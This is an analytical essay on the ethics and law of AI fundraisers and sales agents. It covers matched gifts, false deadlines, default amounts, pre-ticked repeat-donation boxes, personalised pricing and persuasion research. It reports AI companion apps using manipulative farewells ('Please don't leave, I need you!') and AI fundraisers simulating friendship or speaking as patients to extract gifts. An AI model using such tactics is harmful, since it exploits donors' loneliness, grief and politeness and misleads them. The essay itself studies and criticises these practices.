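In a matching offer, a wealthy donor promises to add money when other people give, usually a dollar for each dollar, up to a limit and before a deadline. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested such offers in letters to more than 50,000 previous donors to a nonprofit. The offer raised both the share of people who gave and the revenue per letter. Adding two or three dollars for each dollar worked no better than adding one, which is odd if donors were responding to how much their gift would achieve. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* reports that revenue per letter rose by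 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and barely changed in the others.

Matching donations doesn't always increase giving. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) reports a later test with nearly 20,000 previous donors, which found only weak evidence of any effect. Overall, giving rose only after the match deadline had passed. Active supporters tended to respond well, but people who had stopped giving did not respond or gave less.

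Charities with a matching donor often say "Your gift will be doubled". Suppose a businesswoman offers to match up to $20,000 in donations to a malaria charity, and another donor gives $50. How much his gift adds depends on the terms of the match.

| Arrangement | Extra money for the charity | Extra nets |
|---|---|---|
| She pays only what donors match, and they give less than $20,000 | $100 | 20 |
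| She pays only what donors match, but they will pass $20,000 without him | $50 | 10 |
| She will pay the full $20,000 whatever donors do | $50 | 10 |

If there is a 20% chance that the campaign will fall short of the limit, his $50 adds $60 on average. If the businesswoman would give any unclaimed money to another malaria charity, the first charity still gets $100 because of him when the campaign falls short, but only $50 of it is new money for nets.

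Most people who read the sentence will think that the second $50 depends on them. If the businesswoman has already decided to pay, that belief is false, even if a fundraiser replies that two dollars do arrive for every dollar given and that "doubled" is the usual way to describe this. The experiments suggest that the belief can affect whether people give. Damgaard and Gravert didn't state an upper limit for their match, partly so that donors wouldn't suspect that the money might go to the charity anyway.

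The email study lists misleading claims about matches among the deceptions inside political emails, though its summary gives no count. A charity whose match is unconditional can still tell donors about it truthfully: "A supporter has given $20,000 to start this appeal. Will you add to it?" This still gives donors evidence that a large donor trusts the charity, without falsely claiming that the $20,000 depends on their gifts.

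### False time limits in law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive classes false time limits as always unfair. A trader may not falsely state that a product, or a particular offer, will be available only for a very limited time to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the chance to make an informed choice. Britain has an equivalent ban, which may also cover some appeals for donations.

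When software invents the deadline, the operator could argue that nobody had the purpose required by the words "in order to". This defence is unlikely to succeed, because the directive's general rule against misleading statements doesn't depend on purpose. That rule also covers statements about a product's availability, so it applies to false stock warnings too.

In the United States, false deadlines, false stock counts and donation matches that change nothing are ordinary cases of deception, although a state, rather than the FTC, will usually bring the case against a genuine charity. Deadlines that operators choose and keep are generally lawful on both sides of the Atlantic. So is an urgent tone, unless it becomes harassment or misleads people about the facts, but the British fundraising code could still treat an urgent tone as undue pressure.

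### What an AI system may say about time

An AI fundraiser or sales agent may mention any deadline that affects the person, as long as the operator can prove it.

| Message | What the operator must be able to show |
|---|---|
| "We need to order nets by 31 March to have them before the rains" | The supplier's delivery times and the plan for handing out the nets |
| "This price ends on Sunday" | The price on Monday and in the following weeks |
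| "Only three left" | A stock count from that moment, covering everything the customer could order |
| "If you give $50 by Friday, a supporter will add $50" | The written agreement, the running total and what happens to unclaimed money |
| "Please give as soon as you can" | How a delay would harm the people the charity helps |

The safest design doesn't let the model write dates or quantities itself. Staff enter each deadline in a record with its reason and closing time, and a filter blocks any message that doesn't match the record, much as Javo's filter checks prices. The message should also make clear what ends. A donation match may close on Friday while the need for nets continues, and a donor who reads only "Last chance to help" will think the need ends too.

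Operators sometimes have good reasons to extend a deadline, such as a website failure on the last evening, and they should explain them. A charity that extends every appeal should stop announcing deadlines. An auditor can check whether deadlines were kept by comparing the messages sent just before each one with the offers people received the following week.

For donors who are likely to forget, the system can offer a reminder on a day they choose. This gives them the main benefit of a deadline without the pressure, and they can decline the reminder before it arrives. If a donor asks whether she has to decide today, the system should tell her what would be lost by waiting, or that nothing would be.

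## Suggested amounts, anchors and defaults

Few donors have a firm view of how much to give, so the first number they see can influence the amount. An AI fundraiser can show each donor a different number, and an AI sales agent can do the same with prices.

### How a number can influence a gift

An anchor is a number shown before a decision that pulls the chosen amount towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. In the classic 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

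A suggested amount is a recommended sum, which may act as an anchor but can also tell the donor something useful, such as what a mosquito net costs or what other people usually give. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, so it can affect someone who never thinks about it. The $75 that the hospital preselects on its donation page could influence donors in all these ways. It may raise their idea of a suitable gift, look like a recommendation, or go through because they didn't check the amount.

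### What happened on a German donation site

Economists who tested explicit suggestions, including James Edwards and John List in 2013, tended to word them strongly, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the wording. In letters for an opera house's youth programme, for example, Maja Adena and colleagues explained that €100 would let one child take part, or that €200 would let two. Fewer people responded when the suggested sum was relatively high.

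In *Defaults and Donations*, Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014) tested default amounts on Betterplace, Germany's largest donation website. Over 11 months and 683,910 visits to its donation pages, they varied only the amount already filled in, which was set at random to €10, €20, €50 or zero. Visitors who saw a zero had to enter an amount themselves to donate.

| Amount in the box | Share of visitors who gave | Average per visitor | Rise in share of donors giving exactly that amount |
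|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.35% | €1.69 | – |
| €10 | 3.39% | €1.70 | 6.4 percentage points |
| €20 | 3.35% | €1.68 | 10.2 percentage points |
| €50 | 3.23% | €1.77 | 6.5 percentage points |

The defaults clearly changed what individuals gave but had no significant effect on the total. When the default was €20, some people who would have given €10 gave €20 instead, and so did some who would have given €50. When it was €50, few donors lowered their gifts to that amount and more raised them, but there were about 200 fewer gifts because some visitors left without giving anything. Individual gifts varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a real change of 5% in the total.

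The economists doubt that the default amounts worked as anchors. A €50 anchor should also produce more gifts of €40 or €45, but they found extra gifts only at the exact default. Donors may have read the default as a recommendation, or given it little attention.

On the same page, donors could add a contribution towards running Betterplace, set by default to 5%, 10% or 15% of their gift. Here a higher default did raise more money. Betterplace collected about 80% more for itself with the default at 15% than at 5%, and gifts to the projects did not fall. Hardly anyone chose to add 15% unless it was already selected. Donors had come to the site to support a project, and they probably thought much harder about that gift than about the added contribution.

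Regulators have begun to object to this kind of extra charge. In March 2026, state attorneys general wrote to the fundraising site GoFundMe about donation pages it had created for more than 1.4 million charities without asking them (State Attorneys General, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan Group of State Attorneys General and State Charity Regulators Send Letter* (2026) lists among their complaints a default "tip" that went to GoFundMe itself.

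### Two ladders of suggested gifts

Most donation pages suggest several amounts, which fundraisers call a ladder. Suppose the hospital shows one ladder to 1,000 former patients and one with higher amounts to another 1,000, and both pages also let people enter any other amount.

| Suggested gifts | Response rate | Gifts | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25, $50, $100 | 8% | 80 | $50 | $4,000 |
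| $50, $100, $250 | 6% | 60 | $65 | $3,900 |

The higher ladder raises the average gift by 30% but brings in $100 less, because it draws 60 gifts instead of 80. It would need an average gift of $66.67 to match the lower ladder's total, and the hospital would also start the next year with 20 fewer recent donors. An operator that judges its software by the average gift would pick the wrong ladder. It should also be cautious about a test of this size, because a gap in the number of gifts at least this wide would appear about one time in twelve if the two ladders worked equally well.

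### The argument that some number has to come first

Suppose a former patient complains that the hospital tried to manipulate her with the higher ladder. The hospital could answer that any donation page influences donors. If the page lists amounts, one of them has to come first, and an empty box leaves donors to guess what is normal. The hospital could then argue that choosing the number can't be manipulation, because it can't avoid influencing her. Defenders of nudges, which steer people while leaving every option open, often argue this way.

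The hospital decides which effect its page aims for, even though any page will have some effect. Similarly, a doctor has to mention one treatment first, but her patient can still fairly complain if she starts with the one that earns her a commission.

Letting donors fill in the amount themselves may also be a fairly neutral option. Betterplace's visitors gave about as much when the box opened at zero as when it suggested a sum, so a charity might lose little by doing this. An AI fundraiser can't always take this option, because a donor may ask it what people usually give, and refusing to answer would be unhelpful.

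If the hospital suggests whichever amount raises the most, donors may still treat that amount as information about how much to give. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that defaults were more informative when the person setting the default had interests close to those of the person choosing. They also found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. A preselected $75 may therefore influence donors more than a sentence recommending $75, although it gives them no better reason to choose that amount. On Noggle's account of manipulation, an operator that wants this extra influence is manipulating its donors.

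A suggested amount should be based on something that would help the donor decide. The $400 price of a recliner meets this test, and so does the donor's gift last year. A typical gift does too, if the charity calculates it fairly. On Betterplace the average gift was €51 but the median was only €20, because a few large gifts pulled up the average. A charity that quoted the average as what "people usually give" would mislead most of its readers.

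Other numbers fail the test, such as a $1,000 option that nobody expects a donor to choose, added only to make $250 look modest, or an amount falsely labelled "most popular". The hospital's $75 default also fails, because the operator chose it knowing that many people don't change it, but the wrong is small. The donor sees the sum before she pays and can change it in a second. On Betterplace, nearly four in five donors gave something other than the default.

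### Pre-ticked boxes for repeat donations

A default does much more damage when it commits donors to later payments. WinRed, a for-profit company, processes online donations to US Republican candidates. In 2020, Donald Trump's campaign used it for a donation page with a pre-ticked box that made every gift monthly. SBS's *How Donald Trump steered supporters into unwittingly donating millions of dollars*, a republished New York Times investigation, describes how the page changed as the campaign ran short of money. In June, the campaign began testing a second pre-ticked box, known internally as a "money bomb", which added another donation. In September, it made the repeat gifts weekly. By October, donors sometimes had to read nine lines of bold text before reaching the words about weekly withdrawals.

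Stacy Blatt, 63 and in hospice care, was living on less than $1,000 a month when he gave the Trump campaign $500 in September 2020. The campaign took $3,000 from him in under 30 days, and his rent and utility payments bounced. Until mid-June, the Trump and Biden operations had each refunded about 2.2% of what they raised online. For the rest of the year, Biden's rate hardly changed, while Trump's was 12.3%. The Trump operation refunded $122.7 million in all.

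A Trump spokesman replied that donors had formally disputed fewer than 1% of transactions. WinRed said that it emailed donors before taking repeat payments and made refunds easy. WinRed also pointed out that Democrats had used such boxes. The digital rights group EFF published a picture of a preselected monthly gift on a Democratic committee's page in August 2020.

*Dark defaults* (Posner, Simonov and colleagues, 2023) compared eight large Republican campaigns that added a weekly-donation box with eight that didn't. Among the campaigns that added the box, the share of donations that began a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before to 10.1% in the week after. The researchers estimate that the box brought in $43.5 million, or 10.6% of what those campaigns received after adding it, and caused $2.9 million in extra refunds.

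Refunds surely understate how many donors signed up for weekly gifts by accident, though nobody knows the number because the researchers never asked donors what they had intended. Donors got back only about seven cents of each extra dollar, which a defender could cite as evidence that most were content. But people who started a weekly series made a first gift as large as before, and someone who knew that $50 would leave her account every week until the election would probably have picked a smaller sum. The box also increased refunds of weekly gifts but not of other gifts, which suggests that many people had signed up by accident. In a pilot experiment, about half of the people who bought something through a similar box didn't notice that they had.

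The attorneys general of Minnesota, New York, Connecticut and Maryland began investigating WinRed in 2021. WinRed sued to stop them, arguing that only federal election law applied to it. In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Minnesota's investigation continue under the state's ordinary law against deceptive practices. The court explained that a clear notice could make a pre-checked box lawful by preventing confusion, even though Minnesota doesn't specifically require a notice.

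The Federal Election Commission (FEC) voted unanimously to send Congress proposals that included new rules on repeat donations (*Commission transmits 2021 legislative recommendations*, 2021). According to a staff memo from the FPPC, California's campaign finance regulator, the FEC wanted campaigns to get donors' active consent and to cancel repeat gifts immediately on request. California adopted the consent rule through the California Assembly's *AB 775* (2022). Under the California Government Code, failing to untick a box does not count as consent. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, describes a similar rule in Maryland.

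The boxes are still in use. On 4 November 2026, the day after the midterm elections, Money Talks News' *The Election's Over. 5 Ways Your Donation Could Keep Costing You* (2026) warned readers that such a box could lead to months of further charges.

California's rule covers political donations, but the reasoning also applies to charities and shops. An AI fundraiser can create the same trap without a box by texting a donor, "I'll repeat your $50 every month unless you tell me not to." People leave texts unanswered for many reasons, so silence is poor evidence that they agree. The system should set up a repeat payment only after the donor has said yes to a separate question that states the amount, the frequency and how to stop.

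### Invented "was" prices

Shops can also mislead customers with an earlier price. A sofa marked "Was $1,200, now $850" looks like a bargain because of the first price, which also suggests that other people thought the sofa was worth $1,200. If the shop never seriously offered the sofa at that price, it has given the customer a false reason to buy.

Under the FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1964), a former price is a fair comparison if the seller offered the article to the public at that price, regularly and in good faith, for a reasonably substantial period. In one example, a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting few or no sales, then advertises a cut from $10 to $7.50. The guides call this bargain false even though the pen was offered at $10. But a former price isn't fictitious merely because nobody paid it. The guides are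 advice on how to obey the law against deception, and they don't define a reasonably substantial period in days. EU law is more precise, since a shop that announces a reduction must normally show its lowest price from the previous 30 days.

An AI sales agent should take any former price it quotes from the shop's price history, not make one up. Likewise, an AI fundraiser should tell a donor "people like you usually give $150" only if the charity's donation records support it.

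Personalized pricing makes a "was" price harder to defend. If software has offered the same sofa to 500 customers at 300 different prices, the shop may have no regular public price to compare with the current one.

### Prices set for one customer

An AI sales agent can use a customer's past purchases and what she types to estimate the most she would pay. Suppose a sofa costs the shop $500 and has two possible buyers.

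| The most each would pay | Best single price for the shop | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| $900 and $600 | $900, and one person buys | $900 and $600 |
| $900 and $750 | $750, and both buy | $900 and $750 |

In the first case, personal prices let the second customer buy a sofa that would have been too expensive for her at the single price, which is the best argument for personal prices. In the second case, they make the first customer pay $150 more for the same sofa. If the estimates are accurate, the shop takes the whole gain in both cases, because each customer pays the most she was willing to pay.

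Market traders have always guessed what a buyer can afford, but a buyer who haggles knows that the price can move and can guess what the trader will accept. A customer who tells a shop's chat assistant that her old sofa has collapsed and her parents arrive on Friday thinks she is explaining what she needs, and may not realise that she is also raising the price.

In New York, a business that uses personal data to set individual prices must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025). The law took effect on 10 November 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that a federal judge dismissed a constitutional challenge by the National Retail Federation.

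Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) explains that personal data means anything someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, and that each violation can cost up to $1,000. If each customer counted as a separate violation, a shop that hid the practice from 10,000 people could owe $10 million. But the state's attorney general must first send a letter setting out the alleged violations. Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) also lists several exceptions, including some discounts for existing subscribers.

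On 8 January 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart about reports that shoppers were paying different prices for identical products from the same shops. According to LexBlog, James considers a price personalised when an algorithm uses a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to inform it. On that reading, an AI agent that reads a customer's messages before deciding on a discount would probably have to display the required disclosure. California's attorney general began a wider inquiry the same month, under a privacy law that limits what businesses may use personal data for.

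The required sentence doesn't tell the customer whether she is paying more or less than other people, or which of her data affected the price. Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance Based Pricing in State AGs Crosshairs* (2026) reports that James backed a bill in March to ban personalised algorithmic pricing altogether, and that New Jersey's governor supported a ban there.

### Gifts suggested to one donor

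New York's law covers the prices of goods and services, so it doesn't apply to a charity that suggests $40 to one donor and $400 to another. The distinction makes sense because a donor can ignore the suggestion and give what she likes, while a customer who refuses a personalized price can't buy the product.

Personal suggestions can also benefit both sides. Suppose the 20 former patients who gave nothing when they saw the hospital's higher ladder would each have given $25 if they had seen the lower one. Software that could identify them would show them the lower ladder and everyone else the higher one, raising $4,400 instead of $4,000 or $3,900. Real software would make mistakes, but several experiments reviewed by Altmann and colleagues indicate that ladders based on people's earlier gifts can increase donations overall.

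Earlier gifts to the same charity are also the fairest basis for a personal suggestion. Donors expect a charity to remember them, and the system can easily say where the number came from: "You gave $50 last year. Would you like to give the same again?" Few donors would expect the system to estimate the value of their house or notice that they agree to larger gifts late at night. The system shouldn't suggest a number that the operator would be embarrassed to explain to the donor.

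Even if the first suggested amount is fair, repeated increases can make later ones unfair. A system that suggests 20% more each year will move a donor who always agrees from $50 to $124 in five years, though no single request looks greedy. The system should be able to suggest the same amount or a smaller one, especially to someone who has mentioned losing a job or retiring.

It should also not suggest more than a limit the donor has stated, until she changes it. The system suggested $34 a month to Margaret, which sounds like less than her $50 limit but comes to $408 over a year, more than eight times that limit.

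## Personalised appeals and simulated friendship

An AI fundraiser can tailor both its wording and the amount it suggests to each donor. Phillips's *AI won't fix fundraising* describes a Blackbaud agent that appears to profile people using donor records, predictions and wealth data. The agent then contacts them by text, email or avatar, and can complete a gift itself. A YouGov survey found the British public mostly opposed to personalised AI appeals, but the term covers quite different practices.

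A hospital can tailor an appeal to what someone cares about, writing to a retired nurse about staff training and to a new father about the maternity ward. It can also tailor appeals to people's weaknesses, for example by writing to the nurse late at night because she agrees to more when she is tired. Or it can befriend someone in order to ask for money, sending months of birthday texts and friendly questions that make refusing feel like letting down a friend.

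Fitting an appeal to what someone cares about resembles good listening. Suppose a hospital writes to a nurse asking her to support training because it has learned that she cares about it. The letter offers her a reason she can weigh, and she would hardly mind hearing why she got it. She would mind hearing that it came at eleven at night because she would be tired then, since her tiredness is no reason to support training. A bond with the hospital is no reason either, because the training is worth the same whether or not the hospital remembered her birthday. A good listener may also learn that this is a bad time to ask. If the nurse mentions that her roof has collapsed, the hospital should leave her alone for a while rather than offer her instalments.

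One message can do more than one of these things. The text that Margaret received near the anniversary of her husband's death matched her interests, because it was about recliners for the ward where he died. It also reached her in the week when she would find it hardest to refuse. Tuning software for revenue does not separate her interests from her grief, because both help predict a gift. The operator has to separate them, for example by letting the system use what donors have told it about their interests but not the times and moods that tend to make them give in.

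Even an appeal to someone's real interests can mislead. Suppose a hospital spends 5% of its gifts on the chapel and 5% on research. If its AI system writes to religious donors only about the chapel and to scientists only about research, both groups may badly overestimate how much of their money goes to what they value.

### Does personalisation raise more money?

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared appeals written by humans with appeals written by a language model, GPT-4.5, in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short posts in the style of X, supposedly from six cancer charities, and could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. The model wrote three of the posts and humans wrote three. Each set of three had one generic post, one tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and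 one tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal meant for young, secular women on the left. Participants didn't know who had written the posts or for whom.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 students trained in behavioural science | 164 members of the public, with a bonus for the best posts |
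| Average share of the bonus given to an AI-written post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Average share given to a human-written post | 12.7% | 10.5% |

The AI-written posts did better both times, but only by 0.15 and 0.28 cents a post. All six posts competed for the same ten cents, so the experiments don't show that AI-written appeals would increase total giving. The AI-written posts had longer words, a more positive tone and more moral language than the human-written ones, but nobody has tested whether these differences explain their advantage.

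Personalisation had mixed results. In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, where the human writers addressed people like themselves, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and wrongly personalised posts 11.0%. Readers in both experiments rated the model's wrongly personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic ones, but wrong personalisation by human writers made no clear difference to ratings, possibly because the model relied more heavily on the profile it was given. Caffier and colleagues advise charities with unreliable data to send generic appeals.

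These profiles are also a poor substitute for listening. Knowing that a woman is 60, religious and conservative doesn't reveal whether she cares about cancer research. The experiments were also limited because people were giving away a few cents of the researchers' money, the posts had at most 280 characters, and nobody could reply to them. None of the human writers took part as professional fundraisers.

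A later experiment did use professionals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Nearly 2,900 people chatted by text with a canvasser, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or, as a control, with an AI about a neutral subject. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. People weren't told whether they were talking to a human, and they rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers. When the researchers offered them another £1 about four and a half months later, having talked to a canvasser or to Claude had no detectable effect on what they gave.

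The canvassers had to type every word, which probably put people who usually persuade by talking at a disadvantage. Still, the gap is large, and Claude achieved it without a psychological profile of each donor. The researchers had told it to give concrete facts about what donations accomplish. In the team's related experiments on political opinions, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of information it supplied.

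That is encouraging, because rational persuasion should offer facts about what a gift achieves. But in the political experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. A donor who receives thirty claims in ten minutes may feel well informed without being able to tell which are true.

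*Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which 1,952 people were asked to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. A personalised conversation with an AI increased gifts to the malaria charity by 46.6% compared with a control conversation, while a fixed AI-written message increased them by 28.7%. The conversation may have worked better because it was personalised, or because it let people raise objections and hear more evidence. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes the increase to evidence and hardly mentions personalisation. The money also came partly from people's favourite charities, so the result doesn't show that they would give more in total.

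There is less evidence on whether appealing to something a person feels bad about raises more money. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label the tactics in 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give to Save the Children. People gave in 32.7% of the conversations that included an attempt to induce guilt and in 56.0% of the others. Guilt may have put them off, but the persuaders may also have turned to guilt when they sensed a refusal coming. Offers to do something in return were associated with more giving. One persuader wrote, "I will match your donation myself", which an AI fundraiser can't honestly promise because it has no money.

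### When an AI fundraiser asks for help as "I"

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025), a paper by Thomas Talhelm of Chicago Booth and psychologists at Renmin University in Beijing, examined who should tell a story in the first person. In one experiment, 345 people read an appeal about a fictional girl who needed help with a serious illness. The appeal told her story with either "I" or "she", and readers learned whether it came from a human or an AI. They could keep or give away 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money.

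| Fundraiser | Average gift after "I" | Average gift after "she" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Talhelm had expected people to find it strange when an AI told such a story as its own. In a second experiment, about a student who had lost her parents in a car accident, the pattern depended on sympathy rather than on how credible the fundraiser seemed. In a third, about a disaster, the pattern disappeared when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* adds that people suspected human fundraisers of more manipulative intent than AI fundraisers using the same words, and that AI messages designed to pass as human did worse.

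A gap of 25 tokens from changing a pronoun is suspiciously large for an experiment with fewer than 90 people in each group, especially as studies of stories about a single victim have replicated so poorly. The best human appeal also raised at least as much as the best AI appeal. People may be wrong to be less suspicious of AI fundraisers, since an AI fundraiser's operator wants the money as much as a human fundraiser's employer does.

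An AI fundraiser might write, "I need help. I have been ill since March." This is false if "I" refers to the system, because software doesn't get ill. But if the system is passing on a real patient's words, the need is real and the donor is sympathising with a real person. Charities have long sent letters in a patient's voice, and readers understand that "I" means the patient.

Unlike a printed letter, an AI fundraiser writing as a patient can respond when a donor asks, "How are you feeling today?" It must then either drop the role or make up the patient's answer. Koshy and the other contributors to Rogare's research agenda warn that automated, personalised messages could sideline communities in the telling of their own stories. A system that improvises as the patient does this literally, because it speaks for her to people she will never hear from.

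A safer design attributes Amina's words to her, with a line such as "Amina agreed that we could share this with you." The system then quotes her exactly and answers questions as itself. If the charity itself needs help, it can write "We need help."

### Companion apps that won't let people leave

Companies that sell AI companions have gone furthest in building bonds with their customers. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance and earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements, so they profit when people keep talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how six popular apps respond when a customer tries to leave. They used a language model to play the customer in 1,200 short chats, each ending with a goodbye.

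On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics:

- suggesting that the person was leaving too soon
- hinting at something they would miss
- claiming that their departure would hurt the companion
- pressing them to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
- acting as though they needed permission to go

The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, used none of them in 200 chats. Companion apps can evidently be friendly without pleading.

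The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds, and those who read that Jessie wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98. In a follow-up experiment, the promise of one more thing made people more curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the conversation more than people who got a plain farewell did.

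Many participants who kept writing after a manipulative farewell did so out of politeness, even though they knew that Jessie was a chatbot and had met it only a quarter of an hour earlier. In the group that got the plea about being needed, just over half of the continuing conversations that the researchers examined contained a courteous or softened reply. One participant who had already said goodbye told the chatbot to take care of itself. This makes it less likely that donors will find it easy to refuse software.

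An AI fundraiser has the same opportunity when a donor writes "Not this year" or "I have to go", and could answer, "Before you go, there's something Joseph's mother wanted you to know." When De Freitas and colleagues showed such replies to a goodbye to another 1,137 people, the needy and controlling ones made them more inclined to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although it had kept people longest. An operator that looks only for angry customers would therefore keep the most effective tactic. The simplest protection is a rule that replies to a goodbye or a refusal may not contain a question, a request or a hint of something still to come.

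### The case against simulated care

In *Counterfeit Generosity*, Fundraising.AI co-founder Nathan Chappell imagines a phone call in which a warm AI voice recalls that a donor made her last gift in honour of her mother and went to a gala in 2019, then asks for money. She feels that somebody has noticed her, but nobody has. Chappell considers her gift counterfeit because a simulation of care persuaded her to give. The money is real, he writes, but "the relationship that produced it is not."

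He expects this to harm both donors and charities. He argues that people enjoy giving partly because it connects them with others, and that they may lose that pleasure if they discover the connection was one-sided. He concedes that nobody has the data yet. He also predicts that if bots replace human fundraisers everywhere, trust will collapse within a decade, and large gifts and bequests will fall first. The systems now on sale, however, still pass large gifts to staff.

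The main suppliers tell donors that they are talking to an AI, but Chappell argues that donors become less aware of this once the conversation feels human. The politeness some people showed to Jessie gives his view some support.

The difference between human warmth and an AI's is harder to explain when a charity pays for the human warmth. A gift officer may send a birthday card because the database produced a reminder, and may forget the donor after changing jobs. But officers sometimes do become fond of donors, and one who does may tell a widow to keep her money this year. The operator of an AI fundraiser can instruct it to give the same advice. For the widow, the practical question is whether the fundraiser, human or AI, ever acts in her interest when doing so costs the charity money.

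Chappell also has a commercial interest, which he discloses, as chief AI officer at Virtuous. The company's software drafts messages that a human fundraiser must approve, and he presents this as the better way. Approval is valuable because it catches mistakes, but it involves little care for each donor. If a fundraiser spends two minutes on each message, a monthly note to 1,000 donors takes 33 hours. For 100,000 donors it would take about twenty full-time staff, and each donor would still get only two minutes of a person's attention a month.

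### The defenders' reply

Adam Martel, who founded Givzey, says in *Autonomous fundraising* that more than 70% of donors in most organisations never get a call. His vice president has since put the figure at about 97%. An AI fundraiser can answer these donors' questions, remember what interests them and wish them a happy birthday. For most donors, it would replace a newsletter rather than a relationship with a human.

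This is a good answer to the charge that AI fundraisers destroy relationships, because most donors never had one. Chappell calls the claim of necessity "a confession masquerading as an argument" and wants charities to use AI to find the donors who are ready for a human conversation. That would help the donors whom staff then call, but the rest would still get the newsletter.

But this defence is a better argument for attentive service than for simulated affection. A system can tell Margaret when her recliner will arrive and answer her question at midnight without claiming to have missed her. A newsletter is impersonal, but it doesn't mislead donors into relying on a friendship that doesn't exist. Martel needs a further argument to show that Margaret is better off with a simulated friend than with a helpful assistant that remembers her.

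### A donor who enjoys the conversations

For some donors, the friendliness is the main benefit. Arthur, a hypothetical 83-year-old widower, lives alone and gives $20 a month to an animal shelter. He knows the shelter's fundraiser is an AI. It sends him a photo of a greyhound, he writes back, and soon they text every evening about the dogs, his knees and his late wife's cooking. Every few weeks, after a good conversation, the system mentions an animal that needs an operation. Within a year Arthur is giving $60 a month. He can afford it, and he tells his son that the conversations are the best part of his day.

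Chappell's argument is weaker here than in his imagined phone call. Arthur isn't mistaken about what he is writing to, and he does enjoy the conversations. De Freitas and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which AI companions eased loneliness by making people feel heard. If the shelter switched the system off to keep his motives for giving pure, Arthur would lose his evening conversations and go back to the newsletter.

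Martel's defence fits Arthur well, since nobody else was going to text him every night. But it would equally excuse a neighbour who visited a lonely man every evening and asked for money after each visit. The visits would do the man good, but he would still have reason to resent how the neighbour used them. Arthur may be giving partly because he fears the messages will stop if he doesn't. He may be right, because operators decide whom their systems message partly by who is likely to give.

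The shelter can find out why Arthur gives more by telling him that the conversations will continue whatever he gives, and keeping its word. If each conversation costs six cents, as Javo's did, a year of nightly conversations costs about $22, while his larger gifts bring in an extra $480. If he goes back to $20 a month, he was probably giving the other $40 for the company. If he keeps giving $60, he is more likely doing it for the dogs.

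The shelter should also keep requests out of the evening conversations and send them by post, perhaps twice a year, so that Arthur can decide when he isn't talking to a friend. The part of the system that learns to raise money should never receive data on which subjects make him generous. These precautions matter even though he can afford the gifts, because the British fundraising code forbids exploiting vulnerable circumstances whatever the sum. Someone on the staff could invite him to sit with the greyhounds on Saturday mornings, when he would meet the other volunteers, even if he then texted less and gave no more.

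## What an AI should disclose, and what disclosure achieves

Arthur, who texts the animal shelter every evening, knows that its fundraiser is an AI. He may not know that the shelter judges the AI by how much he gives, or how much of his $60 a month pays for operations on dogs. An operator can disclose one of these facts without disclosing the others.

Identity disclosure means telling people they are dealing with an AI. Interest disclosure means telling them who pays for the AI and what it is trying to get them to do. Use disclosure means telling them where their money will go.

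| Disclosure | Example | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "I'm an AI assistant, not a member of staff" | Thinking that a person is reading and will remember |
| Interest | "A publisher pays us to recommend this book" | Taking a sales pitch for impartial advice |
| Use | "About $6 of every $10 reaches the ward" | Paying for something the money won't buy |

Letting someone believe that an AI is human can wrong them even if they never donate. Suppose a widow tells an AI hospital fundraiser called Claire about her husband's last night because she thinks a woman has been reading her messages. She has confided in somebody who doesn't exist, and she may feel that she owes Claire a reply. She might have told the story to an AI anyway, but she didn't get to decide whether to do so.

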